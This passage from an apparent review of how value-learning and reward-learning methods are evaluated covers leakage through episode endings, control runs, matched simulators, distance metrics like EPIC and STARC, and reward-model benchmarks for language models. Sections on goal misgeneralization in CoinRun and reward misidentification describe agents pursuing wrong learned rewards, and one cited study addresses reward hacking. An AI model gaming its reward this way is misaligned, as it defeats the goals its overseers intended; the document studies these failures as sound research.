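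The method then had to learn from the simulated person's preferences what it could previously learn from the endings. In every Atari game except Pong, Christiano and colleagues replaced the end of a game with a penalty when they calculated these preferences, so R* still penalised failure. A clip in which the player died would therefore tend to lose its comparison, and the method could learn that dying was bad only from such comparisons. Christiano and colleagues also told the human judges, in their instructions, that a clip showing a death was definitely bad.

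### Curious agents on Atari

Removing the end signal leaves the rest of a game's design intact. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) measured how well agents could play with only that design to guide them. The agents received neither game points nor any signal that a game had ended. One network compressed each screen into a short list of numbers, and a second predicted the next list from the current one and the agent's action. The agent's only reward was the size of the prediction error, a measure of surprise.

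Burda and colleagues then checked the agents' game scores. One version outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, and another, which compressed the screen with an untrained random network, did so in 70%. Random play is a weak baseline, but in some games the curious agents scored comparably to agents trained on the score itself.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and each hit removes a brick and earns points. As bricks disappear, the pattern becomes harder to predict, so a curious agent keeps hitting them. Losing brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so it also learns to avoid losing. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers arrange their games to lead players through new situations, and an agent that seeks novelty follows the same path. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) relies on this link when it uses game score to measure how well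 reward-free agents explore.

Curiosity does not always lead to higher reward. In Atlantis and IceHockey, curiosity-driven agents did worse than random play. A simulated four-legged robot trained with curiosity learned something like walking, but curiosity gave it no incentive to walk along the track, which is what the task rewards. A value-learning method tested on that robot should therefore get little credit for walking and more for choosing the right direction.

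### When an ending is fair evidence

Real environments also contain information about goals. A delivery robot that falls down a staircase may never run again, and its owner would certainly want it to avoid the fall. Information about R* is leakage only if it would be missing in real use, so an ending that reveals something about R* is not always a fault.

A designer can check whether an environment gives the goal away by asking whether it would have to change for a person with different values. The staircase would wreck the robot whatever its owner wanted, so the danger is a fact about the world. Hopper, by contrast, stops the run when the robot tips over. That rule suits someone who wants the robot to travel upright, but it would cut short the backflips that Christiano and colleagues taught the same robot. A designer would have to rewrite the rule for someone who wanted backflips, so it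 contains part of R*.

The tea and coffee example shows why even a fair cue can spoil a test of value learning. Suppose the simulated café ends a run whenever the robot serves coffee. An agent with a constant positive reward will learn to serve only tea, without seeing any orders. If real customers stay after being served coffee, the ending is leakage. If the real coffee machine blows a fuse and closes the café, the ending will also occur in real use, and the robot may fairly learn from it. But its preference for tea still wouldn't show that the method had learned what customers like.

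People also shape their surroundings, and a robot can reasonably learn from the result. Shah and colleagues list the state of the world as one kind of feedback from which a system could learn what people want. A kitchen where the knives are always out of a child's reach is evidence about its owner, and a game level is evidence about what its designer expected players to do. But if a method learned something from the layout, it is a mistake to credit that to its handling of preferences or demonstrations.

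The imitation software library blocks training of the affected algorithms on runs of varying length by default. Its developers accept an exception when the condition that ends a run is trivial and the goal is complex, such as when a robot must solve a Rubik's cube without falling over. Knowing that falling is bad does little to help the robot solve the cube. Even in these cases, the developers ask researchers to disclose the ending condition prominently.

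### Control runs

A researcher can measure how much the environment gives away about the goal by training an agent with the informative part of the method removed. The agent might get a constant reward, random rewards, or a discriminator that has never seen a demonstration. Its score under R* is the baseline that the full method has to beat.

In five gridworlds, Jena and colleagues compared GAIL, using the reward r = ln D, with a control agent that had no demonstrations and received a constant reward of −0.69 at every step.

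| Task | What ends a run, apart from the time limit | Success with constant penalty | Success with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reaching the goal | 100% | 100% |
| DoorKey | Reaching the goal, behind a locked door | 25% | 100% |
| DistShift | Reaching the goal or touching lava | 65% | 85% |
| GoToDoor | Opening any door, though only red counts | 38% | 93% |
| RedBlueDoors | Opening the blue door, though red must come first | 0% | 83% |

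Perfect success in the Empty task is not evidence of imitation. In RedBlueDoors, the entire 83% success rate depends on the demonstrations. The sign of the constant also matters. When the agent received a bonus of 0.69 per step instead of the penalty, it never succeeded in any of the five tasks. A researcher who had tried only the bonus would have wrongly concluded that the Empty task did not reveal the goal.

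If an agent learns in a control run, the environment leaks the goal, but a failure to learn may mean only that the control was badly trained. Dsouza removed the expert data from GAIL's training, which left the discriminator giving a constant negative reward, and the agent still learned several maze tasks from images. It did not learn when she tried several fixed constants as the reward instead, possibly because of poor tuning or the difficulty of learning from images.

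Tests also need controls in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent trains on recorded runs without acting in the environment. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the true rewards in such data with zeros, random numbers, or their negatives. On several Hopper datasets, the agents still performed well, and a few outscored agents trained on the true reward.

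Li and colleagues trace this to two causes. Offline algorithms avoid actions whose consequences the data don't cover, so they favour behaviour that can continue for a long time without leaving the recorded situations. And because a Hopper run ends when the robot falls, the long recordings mostly show good behaviour. HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, has no such rule, so all its recordings last 1,000 steps. Agents trained on HalfCheetah with wrong rewards usually did no better than the behaviour in the data. The effect also varied between algorithms, so a control should use the same algorithm as the method under test.

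Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used controls to choose their test tasks. For each of 17 tasks they calculated

(true − best uninformed) / (true − worst uninformed),

where "true" is the score from training on R*, and the uninformed scores come from zero rewards, a constant reward and a random policy. They counted negative results as 0 and regarded a task as suitable if the figure reached about 20%. Only five tasks qualified.

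Their own results show how the other twelve could have hidden a failure to learn a useful reward. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and training on R* scores 100, their preference-learning method scored 98 on a Hopper dataset of mixed quality and 94 on a small maze. A constant reward scores about 108 on the Hopper data and about 13 on the maze, so only the maze result is evidence that the method learned a useful reward.

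The same kind of control has cast doubt on some research on language models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points. Rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) replicated the gain from random rewards for this model, but found that they did little for a Llama model or made it worse.

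Much of the help here may come from the starting model. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, which suggests that Qwen had seen many of the problems before. Other researchers attribute the gains to the training algorithm reinforcing habits the model already had, and the dispute is unresolved.

The prompt can also supply part of the goal. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, both on their own and with an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The results differed sharply, even though neither the strings nor the rewards contained anything about mathematics.

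## Simulated people who behave as the method assumes

A test can be much easier than real use even when the researcher fixes every setting in advance and chooses an environment that reveals nothing about R*, because the simulated person's choices may be unusually easy to interpret. The tea drinker was a matched simulator, who chose by the same formula that the method used to interpret the orders. The method never received R*, but it had the exact rule that turned R* into choices.

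### Why a matched simulator almost guarantees success

Most preference-learning methods look for the reward that makes the observed choices most probable. Suppose the simulated person picks tea with probability p, and a candidate reward predicts probability q. The average loss per choice is then

−p · ln q − (1 − p) · ln(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = p. For the tea drinker, p is 0.731. A reward that predicts 0.731 has a loss of 0.58, compared with 0.69 for one that predicts 0.5 and 0.70 for one that predicts 0.9. With a matched simulator, R* predicts the right probability for every pair of options, so no other reward can have a lower expected loss. As the choices accumulate, chance fluctuations average out, and the method settles on R* or on another reward that predicts the same choices.

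This works only if the method can represent R*, the choices cover the options that matter, and training finds the lowest loss. An experiment with a matched simulator is a good way to check these conditions and to measure how much data the method needs. It can't show whether real people choose by the formula, because the experimenter programmed the simulated people to follow it.

Researchers who study inverse problems call this an "inverse crime". An inverse problem is the task of working out a cause from its measured effects, such as the shape of a hidden object from the way it scatters sound. As Wirgin (2004) recounts in *The inverse crime*, Colton and Kress coined the phrase for using the same model both to generate synthetic data and to invert them. They warned that the inversion could then be trivial, and wanted the program that generates the data to have "no connection to the inverse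 solver". Wirgin asks what "no connection" could mean, and the question applies to value learning too. If a simulated person's choices had no connection to the method's assumptions, for instance if the person did not even tend to pick better options, the method could learn nothing from them.

Researchers often test a method on a slightly changed simulator. *AdjointFlow* (2026) trained a method for inverse problems, such as seismic imaging, on data from one numerical solver and tested it on measurements from two less precise ones. On the scattering problems, the measurements differed by up to 10%. This check is reasonable when all the solvers approximate the same well-understood physics. Value learning has no equally trusted equation for human choice, so a slightly changed simulator may still behave very differently from any real person.

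### Coffee on the left

Suppose the café always puts the coffee on the left, and 40% of the time the customer takes whatever is on the left without thinking. The rest of the time, the customer chooses by the formula. Tea is still worth 1 to this person and coffee 0, so R* has not changed. The probability of choosing tea is now

0.6 · 0.7311 = 0.4386,

or about 44%. The same method, which ignores where the drinks stand, infers

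d = ln(0.4386 / 0.5614) = −0.25.

The learned reward ranks coffee above tea. An agent trained on it serves coffee every time and earns a return of 0 over ten cups, whereas the agent in the matched experiment earned 10.

More data makes the result worse. With 100 orders, tea comes out ahead by luck about one time in ten, and the method then ranks the values correctly. With 1,000 orders, this almost never happens. Testing the method's predictions on new orders from the same café wouldn't reveal the problem, because the learned reward predicts 44% tea and customers like this one order tea 44% of the time.

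The café could partly fix this by varying the drinks' positions. If each drink is on the left half the time, the customer chooses tea 64% of the time, and the method infers a difference of 0.57, which has the right sign but is too small. A researcher who suspects the habit can correct for it by comparing the two arrangements. The customer chooses tea 84% of the time when it is on the left and 44% when it is on the right. The gap of 40 percentage points is the share of unthinking choices, and removing them gives the original 73% and a difference of 1. But a researcher who has tested the method only on a matched simulator has no reason to suspect the habit.

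### Partial return and regret

When people compare video clips of an agent, most methods apply the Bradley–Terry formula to the clips' total rewards. If R(A) is the sum of the rewards in clip A, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

This is the tea formula with b = 1 and d = R(A) − R(B). Knox and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call it the partial return model because it counts only the rewards collected during the clip. They illustrate its weakness with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. One clip ends with the car heading for the wall, before it crashes, and in the other the car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward within a clip, so the formula makes the clip of the car about to crash the more likely choice.

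Their alternative is regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let V be the highest return that an agent could still earn from a given situation. If actions have predictable results,

regret(A) = V(start of A) − (R(A) + V(end of A)),

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(regret(A) − regret(B))).

For example, an agent might start five steps from the goal in a task where every step has a reward of −1. In clip A, it takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip B, two steps away from it. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that people will be evenly split. The regret of clip A is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and that of clip B is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of choices will favour A. In tasks that involve chance, regret depends on the expected result of a decision rather than the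 actual one, so buying a lottery ticket counts against the agent even if the ticket wins.

Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of choices based on regret is enough to find a reward with the same optimal behaviour as R*. With partial return, learning can fail even when the simulated person chooses exactly as the method assumes. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10, so the gamble is worth taking. A perfectly consistent person who judges by partial return prefers a clip of a win to a clip of the safe option, and the safe option to a loss. But they would give the same answers if the win were worth only 9, which would make the gamble not worth taking. Choices based on partial return also don't show whether a constant has been added to every reward, which matters in tasks where the agent can end a run early.

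Knox and colleagues used simulated people to compare the two models on 100 generated tasks, in which a van delivers to a destination on a grid. Reaching the destination earned a large reward, and hitting a sheep incurred a large penalty. They generated choices with each model and then used the same model to learn from those choices, so the simulated people always behaved as the learning method assumed. The regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often with every amount of data, whether or not the choices were noisy. This shows that people's choices would be more informative if they followed the regret model than if they followed the other one.

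Testing whether real people follow it required a different experiment. Knox and colleagues taught participants the rewards of one delivery task as dollar amounts, then asked them to compare clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On these data, random guessing gives a loss of 0.69, while partial return had a loss of 0.62 and regret 0.57, so regret described people better. But these figures don't show how close either model is to the truth. Even the matched tea drinker has a loss of 0.58, because that person chooses partly at random, and some of the loss on real people may also come from randomness that no formula could predict.

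Given enough human preferences, both models learned near-optimal behaviour, and with fewer preferences the regret model succeeded more often. However, Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the partial return model's performance, and without that batch it did worse than an agent moving at random. People's departure from the formula may not be the only reason, because in tasks of this kind the partial return model also did very badly on synthetic choices generated by its own formula, unless the researchers worked around the unknown constant.

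### Making people fit the formula

If people don't choose as a method assumes, a researcher can change the formula or try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught everyone the same rewards for the delivery task, then tried to influence how people turned those rewards into choices.

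In the first experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it. People's choices moved towards whichever preference model matched the display, and the learned rewards improved. Calculating the displayed numbers requires the ground-truth reward R*, so this would be leakage in a test of value learning. They acknowledge that showing these numbers would be impossible in practice and present the experiment as a proof of concept.

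Next, they trained people to work out one of the two quantities for themselves, with ten people in each group. Both groups moved towards the model they had been taught. Rewards learned from the regret group produced near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from untrained people. In the partial return group, the learned rewards got worse, which the researchers attribute to the model's inability to determine the reward. So bringing people closer to a method's assumptions doesn't always improve the result.

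They also trained people on the delivery task and then asked for their preferences in an unfamiliar game about a spaceship. Training in partial return carried over to people's choices, but training in regret did not, perhaps because calculating regret tired them. Oddly, the learned rewards improved in both cases.

Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the task with tunnels that led to random places, a question designed to favour a third model moved choices significantly towards regret instead.

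A company that hires people to label clips could use such training, although groups of nine or ten people are too small to give much evidence of how well it would work. The training would not help a robot that learns from a café customer's ordinary orders, because nobody has trained the customer to choose according to a formula.

### Simulated people who make mistakes

Another response is to make the simulated person less perfect. Earlier experiments with the methods tested in B-Pref used a teacher who always prefers the clip with the higher return. This teacher is close to a matched simulator because it follows the Bradley–Terry formula with an infinitely large b, which a method can approach by scaling up its learned reward. Lee and colleagues considered this teacher unrealistic and built B-Pref around five variations on it.

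Besides the error-prone and short-sighted teachers, Lee and colleagues simulated one that chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with b = 1, one that calls two clips equal if their returns are close, and one that declines to answer if neither clip is good enough. The short-sighted teacher discounts each reward by a factor of 0.9 for every step before the end of the clip, so a reward ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the final one. Lee and colleagues did not give the learning methods any information about which kind of teacher they had.

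The two methods tested did fairly well with the teachers who gave no wrong answers, but often poorly with the teacher who made mistakes and the one who chose by chance. On a four-legged robot, the teachers who could call clips equal or decline to answer were more useful than the perfect one. A high score with a perfect teacher therefore doesn't guarantee a high score with an imperfect one, even in simulation.

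But random mistakes are a mild error. If the tea drinker gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, tea falls from 73% of orders to 68%, and the method infers a difference of 0.78 instead of 1. With enough data, random mistakes would have to affect more than half of the choices to reverse the order of the values. A habit of taking whatever is on the left reverses it once it determines about 32% of choices. Of the five imperfect teachers in B-Pref, only the short-sighted one consistently favours one kind of clip. Lee and colleagues tested each fault separately and note that users could combine them, but researchers can only add faults that somebody has thought of.

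### Human labels compared with simulated ones

The most direct check is to run the same method with human labels and with simulated ones, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. In the simulated robotics tasks, human labels ranged from about half as efficient as simulated labels to equally efficient. On the Ant robot, human labels worked better than simulated ones because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped it learn.

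The same researchers collected 5,500 human labels per Atari game. Most agents trained on these did as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number of simulated labels. They often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated labels. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are hard to judge. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did better than even the one trained on the game score. People gave the agent credit for any progress towards overtaking another car, while the score rose only once it succeeded.

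In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) looked more closely at why the results differ. Their agents learned nine games from demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons. The human labellers were contractors with no background in reinforcement learning.

| Game | Human labels compared with simulated ones | What was different |
|---|---|---|
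| Beamrider | Better | People probably rewarded useful steps towards scoring |
| Breakout and Pong | Clearly worse | People cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Clearly worse | People penalised deaths, which the game score ignores |
| Q*bert | Similar | People missed small differences, which mattered little over longer stretches |
| Enduro | Similar | Both kinds of label produced a reward that followed the score |

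Results were similar in the remaining three games. In Breakout and Pong, the learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to miss the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the penalty for dying led the agent to do very little.

Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether careless labelling could explain the gap. They estimated that their labellers had mislabelled 5% to 10% of comparisons, and they added mistakes to the simulated labels. At those rates, the mistakes did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Carelessness therefore explains part of the failure there, but it is a poor explanation for Breakout and Pong, where people consistently rewarded something other than the score. Simulating random mistakes would not have revealed this. The evidence is limited because each reward learned from human labels came from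 a single run.

Imitation learning has the same problem with demonstrations. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* found that the design choices that work best with demonstrations from trained agents do not always work best with human demonstrations. An algorithm developed only on synthetic demonstrations may therefore do poorly on human ones.

Newer evidence is more encouraging for simulation. The proof for the rating method R4 assumes that people sort runs into ratings without error, with each rating covering its own range of returns. The simulated ratings in its experiments match this assumption exactly. Kharyal and colleagues also tested R4 with people, who did not follow the rule. Seven participants rated the reaching arm and six rated Hopper, giving 100 ratings per task. They used 4 to 12 rating classes and often gave different ratings to runs with similar returns. R4 still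 did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones, and it beat the rival rating method on both tasks.

One reason may be that R4 uses only the order of the ratings, so it doesn't matter whether one person's "good" means the same as another's. The tasks may also have helped, because people can easily see whether an arm has reached its target. With so few participants, the result does not rule out larger gaps on tasks where people disagree about what good behaviour is.

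Tests like this are still too rare. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes the review that found fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been validated with outside participants. Muslimani and Taylor, who wrote it, are also two of the three researchers behind R4.

### Language models that play the user

Language models can simulate people whose values are too complicated for a short formula. In the Google DeepMind experiments, Asghari and colleagues used a simulator based on a much larger model than the one being trained. They reasoned that human choices may also be more complex than the learner, so these results are more likely to carry over to people.

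This makes the simulated person's values harder to learn, but the simulator still chooses using the Bradley–Terry formula, which the learner also uses. That formula doesn't account for a person who tends to pick the first answer shown or whose standards slip after an hour of rating. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the method can learn complex values than that it can handle the habits people have when choosing.

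Other researchers write down a user's preferences in words and ask a language model to play that user. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) uses this approach to test CLIPR, a method that asks a user questions and turns the answers into rules such as "Always serve drinks cold." Claude Opus 4.6 played the users, with a fixed profile in its prompt and instructions never to invent preferences beyond that profile. The same profile determined the correct answer to each request, so it served as the true reward. Hyk and Saisubramanian state that this tests whether a method can recover a known profile, but not whether the profiles resemble real people's preferences.

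The test suits the method because a stable profile is easy to summarise as a list of rules. A real customer might give inconsistent answers, or realise that a drink is too sweet only after tasting it. To test one such difficulty, Hyk and Saisubramanian had the simulated user contradict the profile and change its answers during the conversation. CLIPR accepts a new rule only if its accuracy on earlier decisions does not fall, and it accepted 8 of the 33 changes proposed under these conditions.

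They also ran a study with 30 people. On familiar kinds of kitchen request, CLIPR chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 70% for GATE, a rival that works from the raw conversation. On unfamiliar requests, the figures were 87% and 85%. In a similar kitchen test with simulated users, CLIPR had led GATE by 19 percentage points. The tests are not directly comparable, but the human study supports CLIPR's ranking above GATE more clearly than the size of its lead. Even the human study used a fixed preference profile across the methods, so that changes in a participant's preferences would not affect the comparison.

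*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who correct an AI assistant. Three written profiles each listed a user's preferences, when they apply and any exceptions. The method stores what it learns in much the same form, as rules with conditions and exceptions. On one set of test tasks, an assistant using the method violated the user's preferences in 35% of rounds, compared with 74% for the best rival.

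Zhou and colleagues compared their simulation procedure with records of corrections by real users, a check that few of the other experiments described here included. They still caution that simulated feedback can't reproduce the full variety and unpredictability of people who work with an assistant over a long period.

They also tested part of the approach on real corrections. From about two months of coding sessions, they collected 142 cases in which an assistant's behaviour conflicted with a user's correction, and built 19 new tasks from some of them. Assistants followed 32% of the relevant preferences without stored rules, 55% when given the rules as text, and 70% when the rules came with explicit checks. All the corrections came from one person because the researchers wanted to exclude differences between users from the comparison.

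## High scores from wrongly learned rewards

Experimenters usually score a value-learning method by the return that its agent earns under R*. A high return shows that the agent did well in that test, but the agent may have done well with a wrong reward. A "score" can refer to three different things:

- the original agent's return, which the agent trained alongside the learned reward earns under R*;
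- the reward distance, which compares the learned reward with R* directly;
- the retraining return, which a fresh agent earns under R* after training from scratch on the finished learned reward.

A method can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### A coin at the end of a corridor

Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a five-cell corridor, and a coin lies in the rightmost cell. The simulated person wants the coin, so R* gives 1 when the robot reaches it. A run ends when the robot reaches either end. The method uses comparisons between runs to learn a reward that gives 1 for reaching the right-hand end.

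As long as the coin stays where it is, each run gets the same return under "get the coin" as under "go right". The original agent and a fresh agent both earn 1, the maximum. The learned reward predicts every new comparison correctly, and more comparisons from this corridor wouldn't change it. But if someone moves the coin to the left end, the robot still walks right and earns 0.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They had trained the agent on the true reward, but it still learned to pursue something else. So if an agent fails after the coin moves, the failure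 alone doesn't show that its reward was wrong.

The return can also hide the failure. In another run of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. But it kept moving to the right, past the coin, instead of seeking it out.

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough. A value-learning method needs similar variety in its data, such as a comparison between a run that reaches the coin and one that reaches the bare end of the corridor.

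### Measuring the distance between rewards

Comparing two reward functions number by number can mislead, because very different numbers can call for the same behaviour. Scaling every reward up or down by the same factor leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does potential shaping, which adds

γ · Φ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from state s to state s', where Φ is any function that gives each state a number. If Φ is higher nearer the coin, for example, the agent gets a hint at each step about whether it is getting closer. Over a run of T steps, the additions sum to γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). With γ below 1, the first term fades away as the run gets longer, and the second depends only on the starting point, which the agent can't change.

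Gleave and colleagues designed their distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), to ignore both kinds of difference. It first converts each reward into a standard form,

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γ · R(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γ · R(S, A, S')],

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S' and actions A. Rewards that differ only by shaping have the same standard form. EPIC then takes a sample of steps, calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms, and turns it into a distance:

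D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

Correlation ignores scale, so equivalent rewards have a distance of 0. Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of 0.71 and opposite ones a distance of 1.

The choice of steps strongly affects D. This corridor example compares only arrivals at the two ends and skips the conversion to keep the arithmetic short. If the coin is always on the right, the two rewards agree perfectly and D is 0. If the coin is on the left half the time, the rewards agree in two of the four equally likely cases and disagree in the other two, so the correlation is 0 and D is 0.71.

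Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much return an agent can lose by following the learned reward's best policy instead of R*'s. The loss is at most

16 · K · ‖R*‖ · D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R*‖ is the typical size of the true rewards and K is smaller when the sampled steps better cover those that the two policies take. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and K = 1, a distance of 0.06 allows a loss of 96 times the typical reward, nearly as much as an agent would collect by earning that reward at every step forever.

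They also tested the distance in a simulated maze, where an agent must get round a wall to a goal. All the learning methods used synthetic data generated from R*. Two were versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward and an agent together. The researchers designed the last reward in the table, Mirage, to make the distance measure produce a misleading result. Mirage matches R* except at one out-of-the-way spot, where the reward is higher than at the goal.

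| Reward | Distance from R*, random behaviour | Distance from R*, mixed behaviour | Original agent's return | Fresh agent's return | Fresh agent's return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R* itself | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
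| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The original agents from both AIRL methods performed as well as agents trained on R*. Fresh agents trained on the learned rewards did far worse, and the distances indicated this without any new training. But Mirage's distance depended on the sample of behaviour. Random behaviour rarely reaches the out-of-the-way spot, so on a random sample Mirage looked closer to R* than any of the learned rewards. A sample that mixed random and expert behaviour showed that Mirage differed from R*.

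*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) criticised EPIC on other grounds. EPIC's bound depends on the size of the rewards, but the relevant quantity is the difference between the best and worst returns an agent could earn. If that difference is small, an agent can lose most of it while the EPIC distance stays low. EPIC can also report a positive distance between rewards that rank all policies identically.

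The STARC family of distances also ignores differences that average out over chance outcomes, such as paying 10 for a one-in-ten win instead of 1 every time. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random tasks, the correlation between distance and lost return was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC. But STARC distances are hard to estimate in larger tasks. On a simulated arm, the estimated distance between R* and a shaped version of it was 0.90 instead of 0, although the estimates still ranked the tested rewards correctly. Measuring a learned reward's error with either EPIC or STARC requires R*.

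### Training a fresh agent

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a reward function and an agent together from simulated preferences, then froze the reward and trained new agents on it with the same algorithm. The simulated person chose by the Bradley–Terry formula, as the method assumed, so a mismatch between the two can't explain the failures they found in retraining.

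On HalfCheetah, the researchers fixed the number of comparisons at 2,000 and varied how long the original agent practiced, up to 8 million steps. For each amount of practice, they learned ten rewards and trained five fresh agents on each. More practice raised the original agents' returns but lowered the fresh agents' returns. Anyone who used the original agent's return to choose the amount of practice would therefore have picked the rewards on which fresh agents did worst.

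McKinney and colleagues suggest that the comparisons caused the failure. Because the agent practiced for 8 million steps, most of the clips showed good running. The reward was therefore learned from little data on a fresh agent's clumsy first movements, or on how to get from those to running.

In a second task, a gridworld with two rooms, the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents rarely visited the outer room, and some learned rewards gave parts of it high values that the data didn't support. Some fresh agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five reward networks, every fresh agent did at least as well as its original. Averaging barely changed the original agents' returns, so someone looking only at those returns would have seen no reason to average.

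In a smaller gridworld, however, extra practice did not noticeably harm the fresh agents, even though the EPIC distance from R* began to rise after 400,000 steps. The distance can therefore grow without a noticeable drop in performance on the task.

### Rewards that predict choices but train bad agents

Someone without R* can still check whether a learned reward predicts comparisons it wasn't trained on. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that a learned reward can do well on such a test but produce poor behaviour when an agent trains on it. They call this "reward misidentification".

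They took agents trained on R*, added varying amounts of random action, and recorded 324 runs for each task. Comparing every pair of runs gave 52,326 preferences. The three tasks were for a robot arm to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, and scratch an itch on a person's arm.

| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on R* |
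|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the agent trained on the learned reward earned more of that reward than the agent trained on R* did (277 versus 124 in the feeding task), so the agents had not simply failed to learn. A user who watched only the learned return would have seen impressive scores.

The errors came from features that correlated with success in the recorded runs. The spoon almost always approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further in that direction usually meant getting closer. The learned reward still rewarded this movement after the spoon had passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon behind the person's head. In the reaching task, speed correlated slightly with reward, and the arm learned to fold up and spin. Removing speed and other irrelevant inputs greatly improved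 the results there but didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

Even the EPIC distance could be misleading. In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues compared a reward learned from perfect choices with one learned from noisy choices. The reward learned from noisy choices was closer to R* when the distance was measured on the kind of runs used to learn the rewards (0.136 against 0.165), but further away when it was measured on the situations that agents reached while training on the rewards (0.164 against 0.130).

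An agent can also do badly in a retraining test because the training algorithm failed, even when the learned reward is sound. On HalfCheetah with the full set of comparisons, an agent trained on the learned reward earned a true return of 1,237, against 3,447 for an agent trained on R*. The learned reward also scored the agent trained on R* higher, at 816 against 191. Tien and colleagues conclude that the learned reward was more or less right and that the agent trained on it had failed to optimise it.

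A preference-learning method can also cause such errors by raising rewards too much. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a gridworld test in which a method corrected a flawed reward by comparing an agent's runs with those of a reference agent. The reference runs usually won these comparisons, so minimising the standard preference loss gave high rewards to whatever the reference agent had done, and the new agent did not explore actions that might have been better. The method did much better with extra terms that encouraged it to correct wrong rankings only by lowering rewards.

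### The same problem in language models

Language model developers commonly judge a reward model by how often it picks the better of several answers. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well this accuracy predicts a reward model's usefulness. When 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 answers to a prompt, the correlation between their accuracy and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

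The results were different with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model. Reward models built from the same family as the language model and trained on similar prompts led to similar results, although their scores on the accuracy test ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Reward models from a different starting point often failed to improve the language model, even when they scored among the highest. This happened even though the researchers reported the best saved copy from several settings.

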